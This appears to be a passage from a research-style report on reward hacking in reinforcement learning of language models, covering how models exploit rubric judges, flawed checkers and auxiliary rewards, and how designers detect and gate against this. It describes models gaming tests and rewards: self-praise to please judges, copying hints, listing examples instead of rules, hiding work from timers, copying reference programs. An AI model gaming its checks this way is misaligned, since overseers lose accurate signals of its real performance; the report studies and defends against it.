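| Good replies, with small penalties for bad ones | Replying at nearly every turn | The user's attention | Replies per event, precision |
| Right decisions where silence is usually right | Never replying | Timely help | Recall |
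| A warning close to the event | Warning early in every clip | Trust in warnings | False alarms on clips without an event |
| Low running time | Exiting at once, or hiding work from the timer | Correct output, or real speed | Share of programs both correct and faster, under a separate timer |
| Coverage of the expected tool calls | Calling tools until the budget runs out | The final answer | Calls per question, share of episodes with an answer |
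| Good habits at each step | Prolonging the episode | Finished work | Share of episodes the model ends itself |
| Few searches | Stopping after one search | Answers that need several searches | Accuracy by number of searches needed |
| Smooth motion | Keeping still | Reaching the target | Distance to the target, variety of commands |
| Accurate predictions | Staying where nothing changes | The task itself | Success rate, places visited per episode |
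| A judge's approval | Headings, invented context, self-praise | Accuracy | Comparison with reference answers |
| Rubric criteria | Adding more claims | Factual accuracy, relevance | Comparison without the rubric |
| A correct last part | Getting only that part right | The rest of the answer | Full check of a sample |
| A rule that fits the examples | Listing the examples | Rules that cover new cases | The same task with renamed objects |
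| Correct answers about a video | Ignoring the order of events | Use of the video | Shuffled or blank frames |

### Rubrics that reward completeness

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer that a program can check. For each such question, developers often write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as naming a drug's main side effect. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

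In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubric-based rewards and compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same responses, but its grades were not used in training.

At each check, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The most common mistake was to accept a response that met only one half of a two-part criterion. Judges also credited claims that the response never stated, or accepted any text on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes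 as the stronger one, but each type of mistake made up nearly the same share of the total for both.

A better judge cannot fix a flawed rubric, though. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel compared responses from before and after training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

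This may be because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. An extra claim can therefore satisfy another criterion, often without a penalty if it is false. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics, and they trained each configuration only once. They checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, which is less informative about its overall preferences.

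*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar divergence between the training score and a separate quality score. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions, the gap widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak.

### A checker that reads only the end

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a task in which the model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker read only the last two digits of the answer. If the right answer were 47193, the checker would also accept 22293. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint.

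The starting model, Qwen2-0.5B, had learned from a mixture of responses: 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the checker, and 40% were rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint made the shortcut unusually easy to find, so the experiment shows how severe such a failure can be but not how often it happens.

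Reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose the checker accepts a share p of responses, and a share q of the accepted responses are wrong. The reward is p, and the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the reward rises by a third, but correct responses fall from 30% to 24%.

Accepted errors also reinforce themselves, because the more often the policy samples them, the more they contribute to the update. In a simpler simulation with a fixed checker, Moya and colleagues varied the starting value of q. Reward and correctness both rose when q started at 0.1, but correctness fell throughout when it started at 0.5. At 0.3, correctness rose at first and then fell, so a short trial run would have missed the problem. The same flaw in a checker can therefore be harmless for one model but do serious damage to another that starts out making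 the error more often.

### Rules that list the examples

Some tasks ask a model to infer a general rule from examples. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a logical rule that separates them. Suppose train 0 has a red car and heads east, while train 1 has a blue car and heads west. A good answer is that a train heads east if it has a red car. But a model can instead just state that train 0 heads east, and a checker that tests only the given trains accepts either answer.

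Helff and colleagues call their remedy isomorphic perturbation testing. It renames the objects and keeps everything else the same, so train 0 might become train T1 but still have a red car and head east. The checker then tests the original answer on the renamed trains, without asking the model again. The rule about red cars still works, but the statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones is a shortcut.

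The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, whose training included reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, produced such shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. The shortcuts became more common on harder problems, rising from 40 on the ten easiest levels to 458 on the ten hardest. They also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers looked like rules but named individual objects, for example by stating that a train heads east if it has one particular car, or another, and so on through the list.

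These models differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Helff and colleagues ran a more convincing controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of one model with different checkers. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the two test scores opened partway through training and kept widening. The gap stayed near zero when the reward came from the renamed version.

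The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and the renaming test requires a task whose names can change without affecting the solution. The test would also miss a list that describes each train by its exact combination of cars. Such a list still works after renaming but is useless for a train with a new combination, so testing on new examples remains necessary.

### Video models that ignore the order of events

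A similar test changes the input instead of the names. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos. The reward had a weight of 0.9 on the right answer and 0.1 on the required tag. Xu then shuffled the frames and asked each question again. A model that follows the order of events should often change its answer.

On questions from outside the training data, 75–78% of answers stayed the same early in training. This share jumped to roughly 91% between about steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

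Xu repeated the training with a penalty for every correct answer that shuffling did not change. The last column of the table is all correct answers minus the unchanged ones.

| Penalty | Answers unchanged | Answers correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct, but changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

Xu concludes that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part. But many questions may need only one clear frame. A good viewer would answer those correctly with the frames in any order, and the penalty discourages such answers too. The penalty also uses the same shuffling as the test, so a model could avoid it by changing its answers to shuffled videos without following the originals any better.

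The experiment shows that this model became less sensitive to frame order but doesn't establish that it stopped using the video. Replacing the frames with blank ones would test that more directly. The penalty's timing mattered, as it did for the fixes in ALFWorld. Starting it before the jump brought unchanged answers down to 60% within 50 steps, while starting it afterwards left them between 78% and 88%.

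### Testing the checker before training

Designers can look for some of these flaws before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates wrong responses of known kinds and gives them to two checkers, the one intended for training and a stricter one. The wrong responses include solutions that mention the right number in passing, tool calls with the wrong values, and programs that print the expected output without computing it. Any response that only the training checker accepts points to a possible exploit.

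Ray's deliberately flawed checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none. These rates show how easily a search can find such flaws, but not how common they are in real checkers, because Ray planted them. A random search through ready-made mathematics responses, with only the reward as feedback, found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

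The method also found a possible problem in the open-source library math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics responses. All ten contained the right number somewhere in the text but did not present it as the final answer. Another checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it could not parse any of them, so this result does not show how well it would catch a well-formed call with the wrong content.

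Such tests find only the kinds of error that someone thought to include. Comparison with the stricter checker also misses any errors that both checkers overlook.

### Scoring policies that do nothing useful

An even easier test requires only the reward formula. The designer lists a few policies that clearly don't do the task, such as always staying silent, replying at every turn, outputting an empty template or exiting immediately, and calculates the reward each would receive. This calculation would have revealed the boxed "1", the early accident warning and the copied reference program.

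It also shows why the assistant in group conversations fell silent. Apart from smaller adjustments, its reward was 1 for a right decision, −1 for a wrong one and a further −0.5 for an interruption. If the assistant should speak in 13% of turns, it earns an average of 0.74 per turn by always staying silent and −1.18 by always speaking.

The average reward for constant silence depends on the share of turns that call for speech. If half do, the average is zero, which helps explain why Nama and colleagues could prevent the collapse into silence by rebalancing their batches.

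This arithmetic cannot reveal a shortcut that takes some skill. Under the reward for MMDuet2, the streaming video assistant, constant silence earns 0.375, and a meaningless reply at every turn earns less. The trained model talked too much because its extra replies were sometimes good, even though these scores suggest a risk of too much silence.

The test can also miss harmful rewards that look safe in total. The tiny prediction reward in ALFWorld would pass easily, but it ruined training through groups in which every attempt failed. The designer should therefore repeat the calculation with the task score fixed at failure, because on problems the model cannot solve, GRPO will favour whichever behaviour earns the most among failures. A short probe run is a useful further check, since calculations for a fixed policy do not show which behaviours training will find.

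### Logging each term separately

During training, the total reward may not show which of its parts is rising. To make the rising part easy to see, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one chosen habit: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for its own answer, or a set layout. They tried each habit on two datasets and logged the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

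Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, with total reward still rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The exploited behaviour became established between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. Within each dataset, this happened sooner if the behaviour had already been more common in good responses than in bad ones. A designer who logs the reward terms separately can measure this association in the first few dozen steps.

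Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

Under GRPO, tracking the average of each reward term is not enough to spot a shortcut, because the updates depend on how the term varies within groups. Wang's ALFWorld runs recorded the prediction reward only as a batch average, so Wang could not measure directly how much of the within-group variation came from it. The share of groups in which every attempt failed was more informative. It fell to about 25% in healthy runs as the agent learned, but Wang estimates that it rose from about 65% to over 90% in the original collapsed run.

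Separate logs also cannot split a single flawed score into its valid and biased parts. For example, a judge that overrates self-praise normally reports one number that includes the bias. Moya and colleagues prove that this limit is general for a fixed checker that accepts every correct response. Suppose the checker accepts exactly the same responses in two tasks, but those responses are all correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. Training produces the same logs for both, so the logs alone cannot distinguish the two tasks, and the designer needs other evidence of correctness.

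### Using a second measure

One source of that evidence is a held-out measure that shares no code with the reward. In the half-billion-parameter model trained on tagged answers, a separate extractor showed that most of the apparent gain came from the tags. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench the same way. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, but the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

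Judges that run on separate code can still share biases. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise on an instruction-following dataset, the model scored 23.7 on a related benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by another language model, the self-praising model scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that some of the learned habits also appealed to the second judge. The panel of Mahmoud and colleagues had a similar weakness as long as it graded with the rubric, since even three excellent judges can all rely on the same incomplete list.

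A second measure can also give a good score for the wrong reason. In one of the grid games that Çağatan and Zhao used, a hidden score measures whether an agent lets itself be switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for an object to collect and had walked into it on purpose.

### Auditing behaviour

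Finding such a mistake requires reading what the model did. Verma recommends auditing behaviour and checking each reward component whenever the training reward rises and test results fall. Wang's replay of a collapsed ALFWorld agent shows why ordinary quality measures are not enough. Over 12 episodes, only 0.5% of the agent's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for a healthy agent of the same size, and all its predictions were in the right format. But it solved nothing. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous one.

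Audits can miss rare exploits. If a model uses an exploit in 1% of its responses, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Sampling the highest-scoring responses makes finding one more likely, since a successful exploit should be among them. Labels from audits can also guide training. In the last-two-digits experiment, Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted responses and used the labels to correct the updates, and 95.2% of the final responses were right.

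Language models can do some of the work of reading responses. Wang and colleagues built an agent that receives the prompts, responses and scores from a training run, but not the separate reward terms. It compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, measures that change, and searches for the step where it began. The best version of the agent found the starting step in all six hacked runs, at most six steps outside the reference range. Two simpler monitors, which judged responses from one step at a time, missed three of the six. A single boastful answer looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when such answers become common.

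Each of these runs contained one planted habit, but a real judge may have many overlapping biases. The comparison also included only runs with hacking, so it does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Warnings from the training run itself

Audits take time, and some collapses are irreversible once they begin. Wang therefore tested an automatic warning for ALFWorld that goes off once a run has met three conditions:

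- the entropy of the model's outputs has declined;
- its predictions are at least 95% accurate;
- its episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length.

The conditions can arise at different times, so the rule applies to the run's whole history. All three conditions are necessary because entropy also falls in successful runs. In one such run, entropy dropped to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

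Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then tested the rule on 14 others. It flagged all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It also flagged one of the 11 runs that did not collapse. That run later scored 38.6% in a larger evaluation, below the matching baseline's 42.9%, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

Three collapses are too few to estimate how reliable the rule is, and Wang did not score the five later collapses. The lead times are also measured to the point where success had almost vanished. The fixes worked only before success began to decline, so a warning 13 steps before that point could have come too late.

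The rule also covers only one kind of failure. It does not cover two 8-billion-parameter models that collapsed when they learned the prediction task through supervised learning, because their episodes did not stretch to the limit. It would also miss a controller that learns to quit early. A designer would have to choose new conditions for each kind of shortcut.

For rubric training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, the model sees the rubric along with the question and writes ten responses. The same model then calculates how probable those responses are with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The gap is

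Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric.

If the two averages are −1.3 and −1.0, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the responses with the rubric in view. As the gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary behaviour becomes more like its behaviour with the rubric in view. If training instead teaches tricks that fool a weak judge, the ordinary responses should stop becoming more like those written with the rubric.

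In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward did not show this peak, since it was still at or near its highest value at the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, at a much lower cost than having three leading models grade every criterion.

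It does not show which criteria the model has exploited, and it uses the rubric as the standard. With the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's responses when it judged without the rubric.

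## Does it help to pay for form and timing only when the answer is right?

In matched experiments, giving auxiliary rewards only for successful attempts prevented most of the collapses caused by adding those rewards to the task reward, though it usually reduced accuracy modestly. Designers do this with a gate, which multiplies the auxiliary terms by a measure of task success. A gate helps much less when the model almost never succeeds, because it then gives almost no auxiliary reward.

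### Four outcomes under three rules

Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating. With one auxiliary term, the reward is

R = P × (1 + λX) / (1 + λ).

P is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, X is 1 if the response satisfies the auxiliary term, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The division keeps the highest reward at 1. The table compares this gate at λ = 1 with the average of P and X and with their minimum, which is the AND rule from the mathematics experiments.

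| Outcome | Sum (average) | Gate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, badly formatted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A summed reward and a gated reward, which counts format only when the answer is right, differ only when an answer is wrong but well formatted. The difference matters most when every answer in a group is wrong. The summed reward then reinforces the well-formatted ones, however small the format weight. With the gated reward, every rollout gets zero, so the group has no effect on the model.

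When every rollout is right, GRPO still cancels the size of the bonus, but the update then only favours some right answers over others, as the designer intended.

### Why the shortcut loses

The three-action model shows how the gate changes the outcome of training. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, averaging the two terms gave the shortcut 0.55 and the worked attempt 0.505. Under the gate with λ = 1, the worked attempt still earns 0.505, but the shortcut earns only 0.1, because it gets nothing for satisfying the auxiliary term alone. In general, the worked attempt now leads by

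(1 − η)ρ / (1 + λ).

Li and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, given this lead, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the worked attempt to 1 if η is below 1 and ρ is above zero. The result holds for any positive λ, any group size of at least two, any step size, and any starting policy that gives every action some probability.

The proof reverses the pairing argument behind Theorem 1. In a fraction η of cases, both actions earn the full reward. In the rest, the shortcut earns nothing, while the worked attempt sometimes earns 1/(1 + λ). The worked attempt's reward is therefore never lower than the shortcut's and sometimes higher, and a higher reward never lowers a rollout's advantage. With the same starting policy as before, worked attempts rose from 45% to 99% of responses after 395 updates.

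In the theorem, both actions have the same chance η of satisfying both terms, but a brevity reward can break this assumption. Suppose long solutions are right 50% of the time but never brief, while quick attempts are right 30% of the time and always brief. With λ = 1, the long solution earns 0.25 on average and the quick attempt earns 0.3, so the gate favours the less accurate one. The quick attempt earns more whenever its success rate exceeds 1/(1 + λ) of the long solution's. A gate with λ = 1 can therefore favour giving up almost half of the model's accuracy for brevity, but it will not favour a guess that is hardly ever right.

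### Results in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained the same models on the same problems, either with the gate or with a reward for correctness alone. They again used a 200-token brevity reward and a reward for negative answers.

| Model and reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean tokens | Brevity: right and under 200 tokens | Negative: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% | 0.481 |
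| Qwen3-1.7B, gate | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-4B, gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 |

On the larger model, the gate made responses 44% shorter and lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581, whereas the additive reward lowered it to 0.220. The gate also reverses the ranking that had favoured bare guesses. Of the three trained 4B models, the one trained with the gate gets 0.385 under the gated formula, the correctness-only model 0.31, and the collapsed model 0.207.

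The loss is somewhat larger for a user who takes only one answer, since single-try accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.8%. About 37% of the gated model's responses were short and wrong, compared with 8% after correctness-only training. The gate gives no reward for wrong responses, whatever their length, so the model may have learned to answer briefly on problems it can solve and then done the same on problems it cannot.

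With the gated negative-answer reward, accuracy stayed at the level reached by rewarding correctness alone, and the models gave negative answers about as often as they should. Almost no response could be both right and wrongly negative, so the gated reward was nearly the same as a reward for correctness.

The size of the bonus mattered little. As λ varied from 0.25 to 4, the smaller model's single-try accuracy under the gated brevity reward stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%. It was 31.0% with correctness alone and 11.9% with the additive reward. With both auxiliary terms at once, single-try accuracy under the gated reward was 25.5% for the smaller model and 45.2% for the larger, compared with less than 2% for each under the additive reward.

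The two Llama models lost more accuracy under the gated reward than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. With a 128-token threshold, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.7% and 62.7% under the gated reward, compared with about 77% when trained on correctness alone. The 8B model kept much of its accuracy even under the additive reward, so gating had less lost accuracy to recover. With a 512-token threshold, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 66.3% under the gated reward, compared with 57.9% under the additive reward and 70.8% with correctness alone.

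### Results on program speed

The programming experiments used the same gate with a bonus for running in under 60 ms or under 3 ms.

| Model and reward | 60 ms: pass@4 | 60 ms: correct and faster than the human solution | 60 ms: mean time | 3 ms: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, correctness only | 0.325 | 10.3% | 359 ms | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, gate | 0.355 | 9.9% | 307 ms | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 0.593 | 16.4% | 486 ms | 0.593 |
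| Qwen3-4B, gate | 0.595 | 21.5% | 434 ms | 0.585 |

The gate preserved correctness in every case. The evidence that it also produced faster programs comes mainly from the larger model, whose share of programs that were both correct and faster than the human solution rose by five percentage points. The additive reward reached a similar share, 20.1%, but lowered pass@4 to 0.350. The smaller model's mean time fell, but that mean includes failed programs, and the model's share of correct programs that beat the human solution did not rise.

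Some of the speed gains were real optimisations. In one example, the smaller model, trained only for correctness, wrote a loop whose work grew with the square of the input size. After training with the gate, the model solved the same problem in a single pass using running totals.

### Why the minimum of the two terms failed

Like a gate, the minimum withholds the auxiliary reward from wrong answers. But, as in the mathematics experiments, it also gives no reward for right answers that miss the auxiliary target.

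Before training, 0.6% of the smaller Qwen model's responses and 0.3% of the larger one's were correct and short. If such responses were equally likely on every problem, at least 95% of groups of eight responses would contain none. When the gate also rewarded long correct answers, the share of rewarded responses rose to 6.8% for the smaller model and 4.9% for the larger one.

In the three-action model, taking the minimum of the two terms makes the actions tie, because each earns a reward only in the share η of cases where it satisfies both. Guesses had an advantage in the brevity experiments because they were always short and were right 12–20% of the time.

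The difference between the minimum and the gate was larger for the Llama models with the negative-answer reward. With the minimum, pass@4 was 0.083 for the 3B model and 0.235 for the 8B model, while with the gate it was about 0.94 for both. A gate has to keep rewarding the main task when the model can't meet the auxiliary target.

### Choosing which term to trust

The formula requires someone to choose the primary term. Trust-Anchored Gating automates this choice with short probe runs. Each probe starts from the original model and trains on a single reward term for 300 steps. The term whose probe moves least from the original model becomes the gate. The probes are then discarded, and training restarts from the original model.

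To measure the movement, Li and colleagues sample responses from the probe and calculate, for every token,

log(probability under the probe / probability under the original model).

The drift is the average over all tokens. It is large if the probe often writes text that the original model would almost never write, such as a bare answer template.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the drift was 0.29 for the correctness probe and 3.47 for the brevity probe. Across all eight pairs of probes in mathematics and programming, the auxiliary term caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the method selected correctness every time.

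The responses must be sampled from the probe, because text from the original model hardly ever contains the new shortcut and so can't be used to measure how unusual the shortcut is. When Li and colleagues sampled from the original Qwen3-4B instead, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, which would have made brevity the gate.

Drift measures how unfamiliar a behaviour is to the model, and a familiar behaviour may not be the one the designer wants. In the three-action model, a fully trained probe's drift is the negative logarithm of its action's starting probability. If the policy starts with 60% shortcuts and 10% worked attempts, the shortcut's drift is 0.51 and the worked attempt's is 2.3, so the method would select the wrong term. It could select a format term for the same reason if the model already uses that format. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement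 with the true goal. A designer who already knows the main task can name it as the gate and skip the probes, each of which uses about 7.5% as many samples as the main run.

### A smooth gate for a search agent

Verma used a gate to repair the search agent whose composite reward had led to collapse. With the F1 score for word overlap still as the primary term, the new reward was

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × A.

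A is the weighted grounding reward minus the penalties for searches, repeated queries and malformed calls. The sigmoid function is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The next table shows the gate's value and the total reward when A is 0.4.

| F1 | Gate, F1 × σ(F1) | Gated reward | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.29 | 1.4 |

The sigmoid makes little difference because it only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over this range. Multiplying A by F1 alone would give a similar curve.

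Verma then removed or changed parts of the system and rated how strongly each result supported a conclusion. One of these parts was Clip-Cov, which keeps the policy's outputs varied.

| Change | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | Too many searches, then collapse | Strong |
| Plain sum instead of the gate | Kept running, but did worse | Strong |
| Gate without Clip-Cov | Unstable, worse on questions needing several searches | Strong |
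| Constant gate | Worst of these first four | Strong |
| No grounding reward | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Moderate |
| No search penalty | Paused near step 250 | Weak |
| No repetition penalty | Not yet run | None |

Training with the plain sum did not collapse this time, so Verma concludes that the gate improves the quality of training rather than preventing collapse. A constant gate ignores whether the answer is right, so it is just a sum with different weights. Its poor result therefore supports tying the auxiliary terms to correctness.

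"Strong" here seems to mean that the run reached a clear outcome; it does not mean that repeated runs confirmed it. By Verma's own calculation, if the standard deviation between runs is five points, a designer needs about 16 runs of each version to establish a five-point difference and about 99 to establish a two-point one.

### Does a gate have to be smooth?

Verma argues that a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 makes the updates unstable, while a smooth one keeps the reward differentiable. But GRPO never differentiates the reward. It calculates a number for each finished response and uses that number to decide which tokens to make more likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that rewards in this kind of training need not be differentiable.

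The average reward is smooth even with a hard gate, which gives the bonus only when the answer is right. If the model answers correctly with probability p and then receives a bonus b, its average bonus is p × b, which changes gradually as training changes p.

Any benefit of the smooth gate must therefore come from the credit it gives partly right answers. Suppose four answers all have an F1 of 0.5, and retrieved passages support two of them. A hard gate that requires an exact match gives all four the same reward. The smooth gate gives the two supported answers slightly more than the other two, so the model can learn to use its sources before it answers perfectly.

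In such a group, though, the auxiliary terms again determine the whole update. Verma's training did not divide by the standard deviation, which kept this effect small, but ordinary GRPO would have amplified it. None of the listed ablations compares the smooth gate with a hard one, so the smooth gate's advantage remains a hypothesis.

### Rewarding good reasoning in correct programs

Counting a judge's score only when the answer is right can also make a weak judge safer to use. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to score the reasoning a model writes before its code. For the training data, a larger model wrote reasoning for each problem, then produced improved and deliberately flawed versions. The network learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

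It was still an unreliable judge. On 219 pairs of real reasoning about code, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the better one 62.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Fan and colleagues therefore pay its score only when the program passes every test:

R = format + correct + (correct × reasoning score).

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. The method is called Consistency-Gated GRPO (Posterior-GRPO in an earlier version of the paper). It blocks rewards for persuasive reasoning that leads to wrong code, and it also lets the model learn from groups in which every program is correct.

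Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way raised its average over several programming benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with only the format and correctness terms. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones. On hard problems it was 9.7% with either reward. The model rarely writes a correct program for these, so a gated term can have little effect.

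That comparison tests a gated reasoning score against no reasoning score. Another experiment compared gating the score with adding it to the reward for a right answer. Qwen2.5-7B trained on difficult mathematics problems while GPT-4o-mini scored its reasoning steps. Accuracy was 52% when only the right answer earned reward, 50% when the reward averaged in the step scores, and 59% when the step scores counted only for right answers. The direction agrees with the other results, but chance could explain the nine-point gap if the test had only about 100 problems, as a companion test did.

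### When the model almost never succeeds

If every attempt fails, a fully gated reward is zero for all of them. This is safer than reinforcing the failure with the best form or timing, but the model learns nothing from those attempts. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of gating nearly vanished when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems of which it could initially solve about 6%. Accuracy reached 17.9% when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, 17.2% when they added the brevity and correctness rewards together, and 20.1% when they rewarded correctness alone.

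Their theory supports the same conclusion. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95, a policy starting with 50% shortcuts and 20% worked attempts needed 1.2 million updates to switch to worked attempts. If both numbers are zero, no action ever earns a reward and the policy never changes.

Clay and colleagues tested two remedies on a single competition problem, which Qwen2.5-7B initially solved in 3.9% of its attempts. They did not use a gate, but when no attempt succeeds, a gated reward is the same as their sparse reward, which gives credit only for a right answer. Each figure comes from 128 attempts.

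| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the right answer only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| After supervised training on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| After training against the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A supervised warm start trains the model on correct solutions before reinforcement learning begins, so that some of its own attempts succeed. In this experiment, the warm start made the sparse reward effective.

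Partial credit worked even without a warm start. A language model acting as grader checked for five intermediate results and gave increasing rewards for reaching them. But Clay and colleagues designed this reward for one problem and tested the trained model on that problem. Partial credit can also mislead. In the bottom row of the table, the average reward rose to about 0.6 although the model being trained never gave the right answer.

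They found a similar problem in the simpler task of reproducing a film quotation. Partial credit for close matches helped a model that seldom produced the quotation, but it led to fewer exact matches than the sparse reward did when the model had already learned the quotation.

For agents that work in several steps, Verma recommends rewarding progress only when a program can verify it. For example, an agent filling in a form should earn credit for entering the right values rather than for clicking, because it can click without entering anything useful.

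A third remedy is a curriculum that starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves to harder ones later. Verma suggests adjusting the gate in the same way, letting partial progress open it early in training and requiring full success once the model sometimes achieves it. Neither version has been tested directly here, but the difficulty of the problems clearly matters. On an easier collection, Llama-3.2-3B started at 49.9% accuracy. Training with the brevity reward brought it to 65.7% with the gate, but to between 26% and 29% with the sum.

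### What should stay outside the gate?

Some auxiliary terms need to apply even when the agent fails the task. An agent that writes malformed tool calls may never succeed, so it has to learn the syntax first. Gating penalties on a correct answer would also leave harmful or wasteful behaviour in failed attempts unpenalised. Under Verma's search reward, an agent whose answer has an F1 of zero receives no penalty for making twenty searches.

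In a later design for web agents, Verma therefore rewards valid syntax and penalizes unsafe actions and loops whether or not the answer is right, but rewards efficiency only when it is. Fan and colleagues also apply their format term regardless of correctness. When every attempt in a group fails, terms that apply regardless of correctness can still determine the update, so they are safe only if a serious attempt can satisfy them as easily as a guess can.

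### Flawed checks and several main goals

A gate also increases the gain from exploiting a flawed correctness check. In the table of four outcomes, a wrong but well-formatted answer that fools the checker gains 0.5 in reward under the sum and 1 under the gate. The GPU-kernel rewards described earlier withheld the speed bonus from incorrect programs, but models still collected it by copying the reference program.

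F1 has this kind of flaw because it rewards shared words. If the right answer is "George H W Bush" and the agent answers "George W Bush", it names the wrong man but scores an F1 of 0.86. Under Verma's gate, the agent then receives about 82% of the auxiliary reward for a perfect answer.

Some tasks have more than one main goal. A translation should be accurate and readable, and a video assistant should say the right thing at the right time. Multiplying two yes-or-no scores gives the same result as taking their minimum, so a response that achieves only one goal gets no reward. With graded scores, improving either one raises the product as long as the other is above zero. Li and colleagues designed their method for one main goal and left tasks with several to future work.

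## Which other measures block these shortcuts, and what do they cost?

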